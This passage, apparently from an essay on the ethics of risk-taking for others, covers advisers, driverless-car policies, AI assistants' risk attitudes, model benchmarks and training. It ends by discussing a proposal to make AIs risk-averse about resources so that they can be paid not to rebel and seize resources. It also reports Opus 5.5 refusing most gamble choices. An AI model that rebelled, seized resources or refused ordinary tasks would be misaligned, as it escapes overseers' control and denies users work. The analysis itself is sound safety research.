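The expected payoff rises from 100 kroner for option 1 to 128.5 for option 5. Option 6 is riskier than option 5 but has the same expected payoff. If every krone matters equally to the recipient, a required view that uses risk neutrality as its standard requires option 5 or 6, and 44% of the students chose one of them. Under Buchak's default with r(0.5) = 1/6, option 2 is worth 86 + 43/6, or about 93, and the riskier options are worth less, so this default requires the sure 100 kroner, which only 18% chose.

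The students do not seem to have deferred to the recipients either. Their choices for another person averaged 3.88 on the scale from 1 to 6, while their guesses about what other participants would choose for themselves averaged 3.04. Like the participants in the experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues, they took more risk for strangers than they thought strangers would take for themselves.

The average for their own money was 3.98, so as a group the students appear to have treated others much as they treated themselves. But 27% chose a safer option for the other person than they had chosen for themselves, and 32% chose a riskier one.

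The other two decisions were hypothetical. In one, the students could keep a job at their present income or take one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. They advised another person to be more cautious than they would be themselves. In the other, they decided how much of a 1-million-kroner lottery win to put into an investment that would either double or halve in value. Here they were about equally cautious for themselves and for others.

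Only 3% of the students took more risk for others in all three decisions or less risk in all three. Another 20% made the same choices for others as for themselves every time, and the remaining 77% varied. Students who were more cautious for others in one decision were no more likely to be so in the next. Eriksen and colleagues suggest that many may have chosen more or less at random, since they gained nothing by choosing well for someone else. Advisers may take more care because they have fees, reputations and regulators to think about.

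People may also take different risks depending on what they expect to learn afterwards. In *The Effect of Feedback Content and Timing on Self-other Gap in Risk-taking*, Lee (2018) paid people a fixed sum to choose between two projects for someone else. One had a 65% chance of paying 70 units and the other a 35% chance of paying 130, so both had an expected payoff of 45.5.

Lee's participants took more risk for others than for themselves if they saw both projects' results immediately after each decision, or only the chosen project's results after all ten decisions. The difference disappeared if they saw both projects' results at the end, or only the chosen project's immediately after each decision. If advisers react similarly, a client's portfolio might depend on how often she receives statements and whether those statements compare her returns with those of other investments.

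Data on real portfolios are more relevant to advisers. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied Canadian households in *Retail Financial Advice* (2017) and found that advisers led clients to take more risk but adapted portfolios very little to clients' risk preferences or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio predicted his clients' holdings well, even after the researchers controlled for the clients' characteristics.

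These portfolios seem to depend more on the adviser than on the client. But an adviser's own holdings reflect his beliefs about returns as well as his attitude to risk. He may put clients into the same funds he holds because he thinks those funds are best for everybody. In that case he is failing to tailor his advice, but he doesn't mean to impose his own attitude to risk.

### Whether common practice supports the permissive view

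Thoma remarks that the required and deferential views both imply that people regularly fail in their obligations when they take risks for others, while the permissive view does not. People fail under a required view if they depart from the required risk attitude, and under the deferential view if they ignore what they think the principal would choose.

This is weak support for the permissive view, which avoids implying that people acted wrongly mainly because it forbids so little. To someone with r(0.5) = 1/3, the first five options in the Norwegian experiment are each worth within one krone of 100, and a risk-seeking person would take the sixth. Students who chose at random would therefore have complied with the permissive view almost perfectly, even though choosing at random is a poor way to handle someone else's money.

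People also often fall short of moral standards they accept. The rules for advisers are some evidence of what people think on reflection, and these rules give more weight to the client's attitude than the students or the Canadian advisers did. The evidence is imperfect because legislators also want rules that are enforceable and limit conflicts of interest.

The experiments with anonymous strangers do not test deference to a known risk attitude. The Norwegian students, for instance, could not ask the recipients about their risk attitudes. In a better experiment, each participant would learn which option the recipient had chosen for himself and then choose on his behalf. If most participants still chose a different option, and could defend their choice to the recipient, the permissive view would have more support.

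## Programming driverless cars that impose risks

The designer of a driverless car's software decides how every car that runs it will behave, and so makes thousands of risky choices at once, whereas a financial adviser usually chooses for one client at a time.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) considers machines, such as driverless cars, that make decisions without continuous human input but are not advanced enough to bear moral responsibility themselves. She treats them as moral proxies, which act as an extension of some human agent, and asks which agent that should be. A driverless car could be a proxy for a low-level agent, such as its user or the human driver it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a manufacturer or regulator who can control the behaviour of many cars. Thoma calls the difficulty of deciding between them the moral proxy problem.

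If the car stands in for its user, the designer should consider a single dangerous encounter, as a human driver would face it. If it stands in for the manufacturer or regulator, she should consider the combined results of all such encounters. Nobody could choose a policy for all of them when people did all the driving, because laws have limited control over what a driver does in an emergency.

Many writers on machine ethics assume the first framing. Thoma's example is the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asked people around the world between 2016 and 2020 what a driverless car should do in unavoidable crashes. Each question was about one car in one crash, and the outcomes were certain. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar contrast for AI assistants, which could act as proxies for their users or as tools whose risk attitude the developer sets.

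### One bet and a hundred bets

The framing matters because people's attitudes to small and large gambles are often inconsistent. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. One bet has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. A hundred independent bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of only $1,500. The colleague would lose money overall only if he lost at least 67 of the bets. Stefánsson puts the probability of this at 0.04% in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*.

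Refusing a single bet but accepting a hundred of them is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory because of the problem Rabin identified with curved utility functions. In Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the colleague refuses the single bet however rich or poor he is. A utility function curved enough to make him do that would also make him refuse the hundred bets. In her abstract for the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* seminar, Thoma says that such attitudes are irrational under expected utility theory, but that the theory does not identify which of them should change.

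Buchak's rule can account for both preferences. If every dollar matters equally to the colleague and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth −$12.50, three about $9, and a hundred about $4,150.

But the rule's advice then depends on how many bets he considers together. Thoma argues that everyone faces many risky choices over a lifetime, and that someone who used Buchak's rule to plan for all of them together would behave almost as if she were risk-neutral. Wilkinson argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2021) that risk aversion survives such arguments.

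The plan is also difficult to carry out if the colleague receives the bets one at a time and knows which is the last. He will refuse the last one because by then it is a single bet. Since he can predict this, he has the same reason to refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. A car designer avoids this problem because she settles all the choices in advance.

### One encounter and 100,000

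Thoma begins with an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The second has the higher expected number of survivors (1.5), but she sees nothing irrational or immoral in choosing the first. With r(p) = p², the second is worth 0.75, less than the first's value of 1.

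As in Zhao's avalanche example, the riskier option looks better as a policy. If a designer must decide a hundred independent cases at once, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has only a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks choosing the first policy would be unreasonably cautious.

In her main driving example, a driverless car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will fall in front of it and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing that car's two passengers. The driverless car's user is safe either way.

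Changing lanes has a lower expected number of deaths than staying in lane, 0.002 compared with 0.003. Thoma expects many people to choose to stay in lane even after reflection, because staying rules out killing two people. She finds that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Not every risk-averse person would agree. Someone with r(p) = p² values staying in lane at about −0.006 and changing lanes at −0.004, so she changes lanes. A risk function of the form p^k favours staying only if k is above about 480. To prefer staying, a person must weight a 0.3% chance of a fatal crash less than twice as heavily as a 0.1% chance. Someone with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) does this, and her r(0.5) is about 0.29, so on a coin toss she is well within Buchak's suggested limit of reasonable caution. The last two rows of the table use her risk function.

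| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in one encounter | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 encounters | 300 | 200 |
| Risk-weighted deaths in one encounter | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Risk-weighted deaths in 100,000 encounters | About 312 | About 214 |

The same person therefore wants a single car to stay in lane but a fleet to change lanes. Thoma calculates that, if the encounters are independent, a fleet that always changes lanes has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people, while a fleet that always stays in lane has about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250.

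This near-certainty depends on the number of encounters. Over 1,000 encounters, the expected number of deaths is 3 from staying and 2 from changing lanes, and there is about a 27% chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying. The argument is therefore stronger for a regulator responsible for every car on the road than for a small manufacturer.

The effect of repetition also depends on how close the options are in expected lives saved. Thoma suggests that anyone unconvinced by the rescue example should lower the chance of saving three people to 34%, which makes it easier to defend saving one for certain. Over a hundred rescues, the riskier policy would then save 102 people on average, compared with 100 for the cautious one, and would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. It would take about 27,000 rescues for the designer to be 99% sure that the riskier policy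 would save more people. So in the cases where caution about a single rescue seems most reasonable, it takes a very large series of rescues to make that caution look unreasonable.

### Deferring to users or controlling the fleet

Engineers usually give a machine an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the machine's goals. For a car, these might include arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents. Engineers program or train the machine to maximise its expected score. Thoma points out that this makes it risk-neutral about whatever the function measures. Engineers who use this standard method therefore tacitly treat the machine as a proxy for a high-level agent, although they may never have considered the question.

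A designer who wanted to defer to users could add an adjustable risk setting to each car. Thoma suggests that a designer who did not know the users' attitudes could adopt Buchak's cautious default. But if every car stayed in its lane, the 100,000 encounters would cause about 300 deaths instead of 200. No user would have chosen this total, since each decided only how her own car should behave in an encounter she would probably never have. A regulator who looked at the total would not choose it either.

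Risk neutrality avoids the extra deaths, but it makes cars act in ways their users might reject even after careful thought. It also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individual drivers used to make.

The best argument for deferring to users may be that states and large companies should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree, including on how much risk to accept. People's attitudes varied widely in Yeo's study of rescue choices. Thoma also observes that users are closer to the harm. They decide to use the car, may see the crash and have to live with the memory, and could find it a considerable burden to feel responsible for a choice they had no part in making.

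On the other side, a designer's decision does have the aggregate results, and ignoring them is hard to justify. Whether a particular car meets a stumbling pedestrian is also largely luck. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that holding only the unlucky users responsible would be unfair, so all users should be held responsible collectively. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would avoid the same unfairness, and that framing the decision from the manufacturer's perspective would then be natural.

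Some conflicts between users and regulators disappear when users understand how their choices interact. If everyone sets their car to protect its own passengers first, everyone may be less safe than if all cars gave more weight to other people's safety, so each user has a reason to accept a common setting. In Thoma's example, however, the encounters are independent, so changing the other cars' settings would not make a user's own encounter any safer. Thoma therefore thinks a risk-averse user would not endorse risk neutrality.

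This conclusion may be hasty, because a user can also vote and may have a view about how the whole fleet should behave. The person in the table would stay in lane in her own car but would vote for a rule that made every car change lanes. The designer cannot choose between the two by asking for her risk attitude, because the same attitude supports both. Someone has to decide which gamble the attitude applies to, as with the investor who feared both yearly losses and a poor retirement.

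Sharing responsibility between users and manufacturers does not solve the problem either. To negotiate a compromise, they would first have to agree whether they were deciding about one encounter or 100,000. Thoma also thinks it would be unfair to blame manufacturers for the extra deaths that users' caution caused, or to blame users for a gamble that made sense only across the whole fleet.

Thoma leaves the choice between the two framings open. She concludes that designers have to settle on one in any given context, that either involves serious sacrifices, and that the right answer may vary by context. She allows that risk neutrality may be right even from the user's own perspective for choices that a single user faces very often, such as when to pull out at a junction.

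### Failures that happen together

The case for risk neutrality across a fleet depends on the risks being independent, as does Zhao's case for risky rescue policies. Stefánsson shows that if one coin toss decides all three of Samuelson's bets, their value to someone with r(p) = p² falls from about $9 to −$75.

Driverless cars that run the same software may all make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software consistently misjudges the speed of cars approaching from behind. If it does, changing lanes has a 0.55% chance of causing a fatal crash; if it doesn't, the chance is 0.05%. The average is still 0.1%, so the expected number of deaths in 100,000 encounters remains 200. But there is a 90% chance of about 100 deaths and a 10% chance of about 1,100. With the risk function used in the table, this is as bad as about 416 certain deaths, so even a regulator considering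 the whole fleet would keep the cars in lane.

Adding more encounters would not help, because the same fault would affect all of them. The regulator could reduce the risk by testing the software, introducing it gradually or requiring manufacturers to use different systems. Until she did, her own attitude to risk would still matter.

Stefánsson also excludes gambles that could prevent the chooser from taking later ones. For example, a few early crashes might lead a government to ban driverless cars, and then the long series of gambles that was supposed to justify the risk would never take place.

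### People who are not users

In the lane example, the people at risk are the pedestrian and the two passengers in the other car, not either of the people Thoma considers as principals. A designer who defers to the user is therefore following the user's attitude to risking other people's deaths. When someone defers to a patient or an investor, the person deferred to bears the risk herself.

Some writers argue that imposing a setting on users would be paternalistic. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a talk on the same problem, Thoma points out that preventing someone from harming others is not usually paternalism. She allows that there might still be something paternalistic about imposing one attitude to risk when several are reasonable. But that suggestion assumes that the choice was the user's to make, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

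The people at risk could be the principals instead. Suppose three people will be in an encounter, and each is equally likely to be the pedestrian or either passenger. Each then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a 1 in 1,500 chance if it changes lanes. When the only possible outcomes for a person are life and death, no attitude to risk makes the higher chance of death better for her. All three therefore have reason to want the car to change lanes, and ex ante Pareto supports doing so even in a single encounter. But if they already know their positions, the pedestrian will want the car to change lanes and the passengers will want it to stay.

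A designer who defers to the principal's risk attitude therefore cannot decide how to program the car until she knows who the principal is. Deferring to the user may mean keeping the car in its lane, while deferring to a regulator or to people who do not yet know their positions favours changing lanes.

The framing also affects what the other two views recommend, though less than it affects what deference recommends. The permissive view lets a manufacturer use any rational attitude, but if the encounters are independent and numerous enough, all except very extreme attitudes favour changing lanes. If the required attitude is risk-averse, it can favour staying in lane for one encounter and changing lanes for 100,000. Risk neutrality favours changing lanes in both cases, so a designer who accepts it as the required attitude can choose the policy without first deciding whose proxy the car is.

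## AI assistants that act for a user

An assistant that books flights, answers email or invests savings mostly puts its own user at risk, so its principal is easier to identify than that of a driverless car, which mostly puts strangers at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's three views to AI systems of this kind, which carry out complex actions with little supervision. They did the work with a grant from OpenAI, which develops such systems.

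### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, which fits the deferential view. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results, and its developer sets its risk attitude. The tool fits the required view if the developer must follow some standard in setting that attitude, and the permissive view if the developer may choose any rational attitude.

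The case for deference is stronger when an assistant represents its user to other people, because they treat the assistant's actions as the user's own. Suppose Maya's assistant answers her email, and a buyer offers a good price for her flat. Maya would accept, but the assistant turns the offer down because a better one might arrive. The buyer will conclude that Maya is holding out for more money. Even if a better offer arrives, the assistant has misrepresented her to this buyer.

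Clatterbuck and colleagues associate proxy agents with the idea that people value their risk attitudes for their own sake, and tools with the idea that people value them as a means to other ends. But even if Maya values her caution only as a means to a good sale, she can still object that the assistant passed off as hers a decision she would not have made.

An AI assistant often acts for a user without representing them. When it compares insurance policies or picks a route to the airport, nobody else takes its choice as a statement of the user's views. Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. The same AI assistant could do both kinds of work, so the right amount of deference may vary from task to task.

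Tools are more predictable than proxies. A developer could offer three travel assistants with different risk attitudes and publish how often each one's users missed flights and how long they waited in airports. A proxy fitted to one person has no comparable record, so its user has to rely on how well she knows herself and how well the proxy fits her.

### Seven ways to divide control

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements between a pure proxy and a completely fixed tool, in order of increasing control by the developer. The last column of the table shows where each one falls on Thoma's scale.

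| Arrangement | What determines the risk attitude | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The user's own attitude | Deferential |
| Deference with guardrails | The user's own attitude, unless it is unreasonable | Deferential within limits |
| Partly adjustable default | The developer's default, moved some way towards the user's attitude | Mixed |
| Demographic calibration | The usual attitude in a group the user belongs to | Deferential, as a best guess |
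| Menu of fixed assistants | The user's choice among attitudes the developer has set | Mixed |
| Fixed for each domain | The developer, who may vary it with the stakes or the type of task | Required or permissive |
| One fixed profile | The developer, for every task | Required or permissive |

An option that gives the developer more control can also defer more to the user. The menu comes after demographic calibration in this order, but it lets a bold woman choose a bold assistant. Demographic calibration may give her a cautious one because women are more cautious on average. Using the group's attitude is a reasonable way to defer to someone who cannot answer questions, but it is harder to defend when the developer could ask the user.

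A partly adjustable default can also produce choices the user would reject. Suppose the default is risk-neutral, with r(0.5) = 0.5, and the user has r(0.5) = 0.3. If the assistant moves halfway towards her value, it uses 0.4 and turns down a sure $35 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. That gamble is worth $40 at the assistant's setting but only $30 at hers.

### Reckless users

Clatterbuck and colleagues think reckless users are a reason to take the permissive view seriously. Drivers can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but it would be unacceptable to tailor a driverless car to a user who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes of traffic.

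The example shows that deference needs limits, but the permissive view doesn't supply the right ones. If the driver's attitude is rational, though reckless, the permissive view allows the car to copy it. It also allows an assistant to ignore the risk attitudes of users who aren't reckless. Suppose that reasonable values of r(0.5) run from 1/6 to 0.6. Under deference with guardrails, an assistant could treat a user with r(0.5) = 0.9 as if hers were 0.6, and take a sure $70 for her instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. For a user with r(0.5) = 0.45, it would still have to choose the gamble over a sure $40. The permissive view would let it take the $40, which the example of the reckless driver doesn't justify.

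Reckless driving also endangers other people, which is reason enough to prevent it on any of the three views. A user who is reckless only with her own money is a better test of the views. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investing assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets. They think developers might have paternalistic reasons not to offer it, but acknowledge that these are controversial.

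Their other argument for the permissive view is based on the freedom that human agents such as financial advisers have. This argument is harder to apply to an AI assistant, which has no career or legal liability of its own to protect. If the argument applies to software at all, it must be because the developer's attitude to risk matters.

### What developers owe their users

A manufacturer's duty of care requires it to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this duty to the risky choices an assistant makes. A developer who never tests how an assistant handles risk is negligent, like a driver who never has her brakes checked. A developer who releases an assistant knowing that it takes unjustified risks is reckless, like someone who drives knowing that her brakes are bad.

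This argument doesn't settle how far the developer should defer to the user, because people disagree about what counts as harm. If a user cares about risk itself, an assistant harms her whenever it acts on a risk attitude she doesn't endorse, so the duty of care supports fitting the assistant closely to her attitude. If her attitude matters to her only as a means to other things, the assistant harms her when it causes a loss or exposes her to an unreasonable chance of one, so the duty supports testing the assistant and setting limits on it.

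Clatterbuck and colleagues' other main argument is about responsibility. Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems will cause harm for which nobody is responsible, because neither the user nor the developer controlled what the system did, and blaming software makes no sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who replies that such systems act together with people. He compares them to a child who carries the gun in a bank robbery while an adult supervises, where the adult is accountable even though the child does most of the work.

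Developers design and often supervise assistants, so they share responsibility for what the assistants do. Clatterbuck and colleagues infer that developers have reason to limit the risks their assistants take, and that a developer's own attitude to risk matters. This inference is convincing when an assistant could seriously harm someone. It is less convincing when Nate's assistant tries for a table at the fashionable restaurant and he ends up with no dinner, because the developer then deserves very little blame.

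The developer's share of the responsibility also depends on how it designs the assistant. Close calibration may shift responsibility towards the user, but an unscrupulous developer could shift the blame without giving her real control. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers could similarly avoid liability by having users approve an assistant's plans at the last second, even though a user without time to understand a plan has not endorsed its risks by approving it.

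If a developer doesn't know a user's attitude, Buchak's risk principle requires caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues report her example of a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver would need her passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. However, a risk-neutral driver might fix them too, because avoiding a chance of death is worth a short delay.

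Clatterbuck and colleagues share Thoma's doubts about a cautious default. They add that a developer's own attitude to risk will influence how it weighs the harm of denying people good chances against the harm of exposing them to losses. This is plausible as a prediction, but it does little to justify relying on the developer's attitude. The user bears both harms, so the developer should at least start from an estimate of how she would weigh them.

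### Measuring a user's risk attitude

To build a proxy, a developer has to find out each user's risk attitude. Economists often use a multiple price list, which is a series of paired lotteries in which the riskier option gradually becomes more attractive. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of ten pairs. In each pair, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, and both have the same chance of paying the higher prize. That chance rises by 10 percentage points from one pair to the next.

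| Pair | Chance of the higher prize | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and then switches to B, the riskier option. Under Buchak's rule, if every cent matters equally, someone with r(p) = p² makes six safe choices, and someone with the cautious curve p^2.585 makes seven. In Holt and Laury's experiments, 56–81% of people were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-seeking, depending on the condition.

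Two people can make the same number of safe choices for different reasons. Someone who is risk-neutral about value, but values money at its square root, makes exactly six safe choices, as does the person with r(p) = p². A travel assistant would need to tell them apart, because it can't infer from the first person's choices about money whether she would risk a missed connection.

Different methods also give different results. People are much more cautious when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and their choices between two gambles don't match the prices they put on them. Answers can depend on the size of the payoffs, whether the wording mentions gains or losses, and whether people have a chance to do the arithmetic. A developer could correct for a method that made everyone look more cautious, but in a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that the methods even rank people differently.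 One method might show that Kate is more cautious than Nate, and another the reverse.

Hypothetical choices are also poor predictors of real ones. Holt and Laury found that people were more risk-averse when the payoffs were real. Raising the stakes made people more cautious with real payoffs but made little difference with hypothetical ones. Holt and Laury concluded that people underestimate how much they will avoid risk. An assistant that estimated a user's risk attitude from a questionnaire about imaginary lotteries would therefore tend to take more risk with her savings than she would.

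An investor might still prefer her assistant to follow her answers rather than her trades. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between people's stated preferences, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the deep preferences that would best serve their values. A timid investor could sincerely say that she wants her assistant to be bolder than she is, like Makins's patient who wishes she were less cautious. Her trades would be a better guide to what she would do herself, but not to what she wants the assistant to do.

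A simple question may measure a user's risk attitude better than a list of lotteries. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers predicted people's behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. People's attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. The remaining 40% matters to an assistant that works in several areas, since a user may be relaxed about flights and careful about her pension.

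Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using this question to sort users into five broad classes, then adjusting within each area. In their example, a travel assistant gets a user to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour before if they answer 9 or 10.

The proposal avoids spurious precision, but a score on this scale doesn't measure how much a user dislikes waiting. Elsewhere, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Pat, who arrives three hours early, and Matt, who arrives one hour early, and consider whether Pat dislikes airports and missed flights as much as Matt does. If they differ only in that Pat minds waiting less, they should get the same risk score, but an assistant should still send them to the airport at different times.

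### Fitting an assistant to its user

A developer can fit an assistant to a user by imitation, instruction or preference modelling. An imitating system learns from the user's behaviour, such as her trades in an app. It can copy her past choices, or try to infer the goals behind them so that it can handle new situations. Imitation has a considerable advantage over questionnaires because it uses real decisions. But a record of purchases may omit the options she rejected, and an assistant cannot infer from her early arrivals at the airport alone whether she is cautious or enjoys the shops there.

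With instruction, the user tells the assistant how much risk to take, for example by asking it to be cautious when it books a restaurant. This suits the simple self-reports that seem most reliable. But the user must know her attitude to risk and be able to describe it, and language models tend to apply instructions too broadly. If she asks for caution with her savings, the assistant may also become cautious when choosing a restaurant.

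A preference-modelling system asks the user to compare options and learns a function that predicts her answers. It can choose each new question to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Because the questions resemble a price list, this method has the price list's problems. People also find it hard to compare options of nearly equal quality, though those comparisons would measure their risk attitude most precisely.

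Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that matching users to ready-made risk classes may work better than relying on learning alone, and they regard the off-the-shelf tool as the stronger model overall. Their evidence supports offering several risk profiles more than it supports using one for everyone. If a user's answers determine which assistant she gets, the assistant still defers to her, though less precisely than a perfect proxy would.

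### The risk attitudes of language models

Most current assistants run on large language models, which may be cautious or bold before a user tells them anything. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares two models' predictions with the choices of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models were more risk-averse than the people they simulated, although o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. An assistant guessing its user's risk attitude might therefore guess differently depending on the language she writes in.

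Newer models more often err in the other direction. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no stated use. They told each model to choose for itself, for a human or for another AI, and to estimate the recipient's preference when choosing for a human or another AI. The table shows the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because it prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10.

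| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

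Five models were more cautious for a human than for themselves, and the other four made no meaningful distinction. Even the cautious ones may have underestimated how cautious people are. If the tokens were dollars, Holt and Laury's typical estimates imply that a person would switch at a point between about 5.0 and 7.4. Buchak's default for strangers, with r(0.5) = 1/6, would require switching at about 3.3, and none of the nine models was anywhere near that cautious.

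A model could reasonably treat meaningless tokens as units of value, since nobody has a reason to want a guaranteed 8 of them. But when Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that each token would earn the human $10, GPT-5.6 Sol did not change its choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash switched earlier than before by 0.67 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.35 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.25.

To test stability, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the gamble with dozens of changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the odds or reversing the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the reverse.)

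A model with a stable risk attitude on one gamble could still have a different attitude at higher stakes. When the expected payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutrality to giving up about 8% of the expected payoff for certainty, and Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. A user who tested an assistant with a small sum could therefore find it more cautious once she trusted it with her retirement savings. She might welcome this, since people also tend to become more cautious as real stakes rise, but she could not have predicted it from the small trial.

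Mikaelson and colleagues also gave models 13 realistic decisions. Most models stayed close to risk neutrality, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. As the manager of a teachers' pension fund, it chose a sure 6% return over an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. It explained that the fund had fixed obligations, a shortfall would harm retired people and the teachers had not consented to the gamble. Buchak and the law of trusts give similar reasons for caution, although a model's written explanation may not reveal what produced its choice.

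Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused in 69% of the token gambles for a human when no money was involved, and in all of those for itself. On a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, so the refusals seem to depend partly on wording.

Better arithmetic does not seem to explain the drift towards neutrality. Two other language models classified the written reasoning behind the choices. Older models usually calculated expected values correctly, but more often let details of the situation override them. Among the choices by OpenAI's models that maximised expected value, the share whose reasoning never engaged with the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

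Mikaelson and colleagues do not know what in the models' training caused the change. A developer who lets such a model make a user's choices without adjusting it has in effect adopted a required view, with risk neutrality as the standard. The experiments cover only even-chance gambles and written choices, so they don't show how an assistant would handle a small chance of disaster while carrying out a real task.

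### Training a model to a stated attitude

Researchers have tried to change models' risk attitudes as well as measure them. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a technique that adds a numerical pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, using Google's small model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave like it.

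They specified the target with a utility function that has the same degree of risk aversion at every level of wealth:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Here x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead. But it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Dhoot and colleagues wanted the agent to have this particular degree of caution rather than to avoid gambles in general.

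All four models readily followed the description when it was in their instructions. Training them to behave that way without the instructions was harder. It worked much better on average with the Gemma models than with the Qwen models, and the results also depended on the description chosen. On tests that changed the format of the questions, the best of twelve trained versions made the target choice 90% of the time for one Qwen model and 95% for the other, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples or ranked answers. On the Gemma models, those simpler methods did as well or better.

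The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Training an assistant to be careful with money could therefore also make it favour quick results over a user's long-term plans.

The success with instructions is encouraging for proxy agents because a developer would not need to retrain a model for every user. But Dhoot and colleagues gave the models a formula and a detailed description, while a real user can offer only a score out of ten or a few remarks about her habits. Turning those into a precise risk attitude raises all the measurement problems that Clatterbuck and colleagues identified.

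### AI that is risk-averse whatever its user prefers

Some researchers want to set an AI's risk attitude for a reason unrelated to the user's welfare. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last. People could then pay an AI to cooperate if its goals turned out to conflict with ours.

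Suppose such an AI has a 10% chance of seizing $1 billion by rebelling, and loses nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it at least $100 million not to rebel. With Dhoot and colleagues' utility function, the rebellion is worth only −100 × ln(0.9), or about $10.54, so $11 would be enough. The AI would also need to believe that people would keep their promise.

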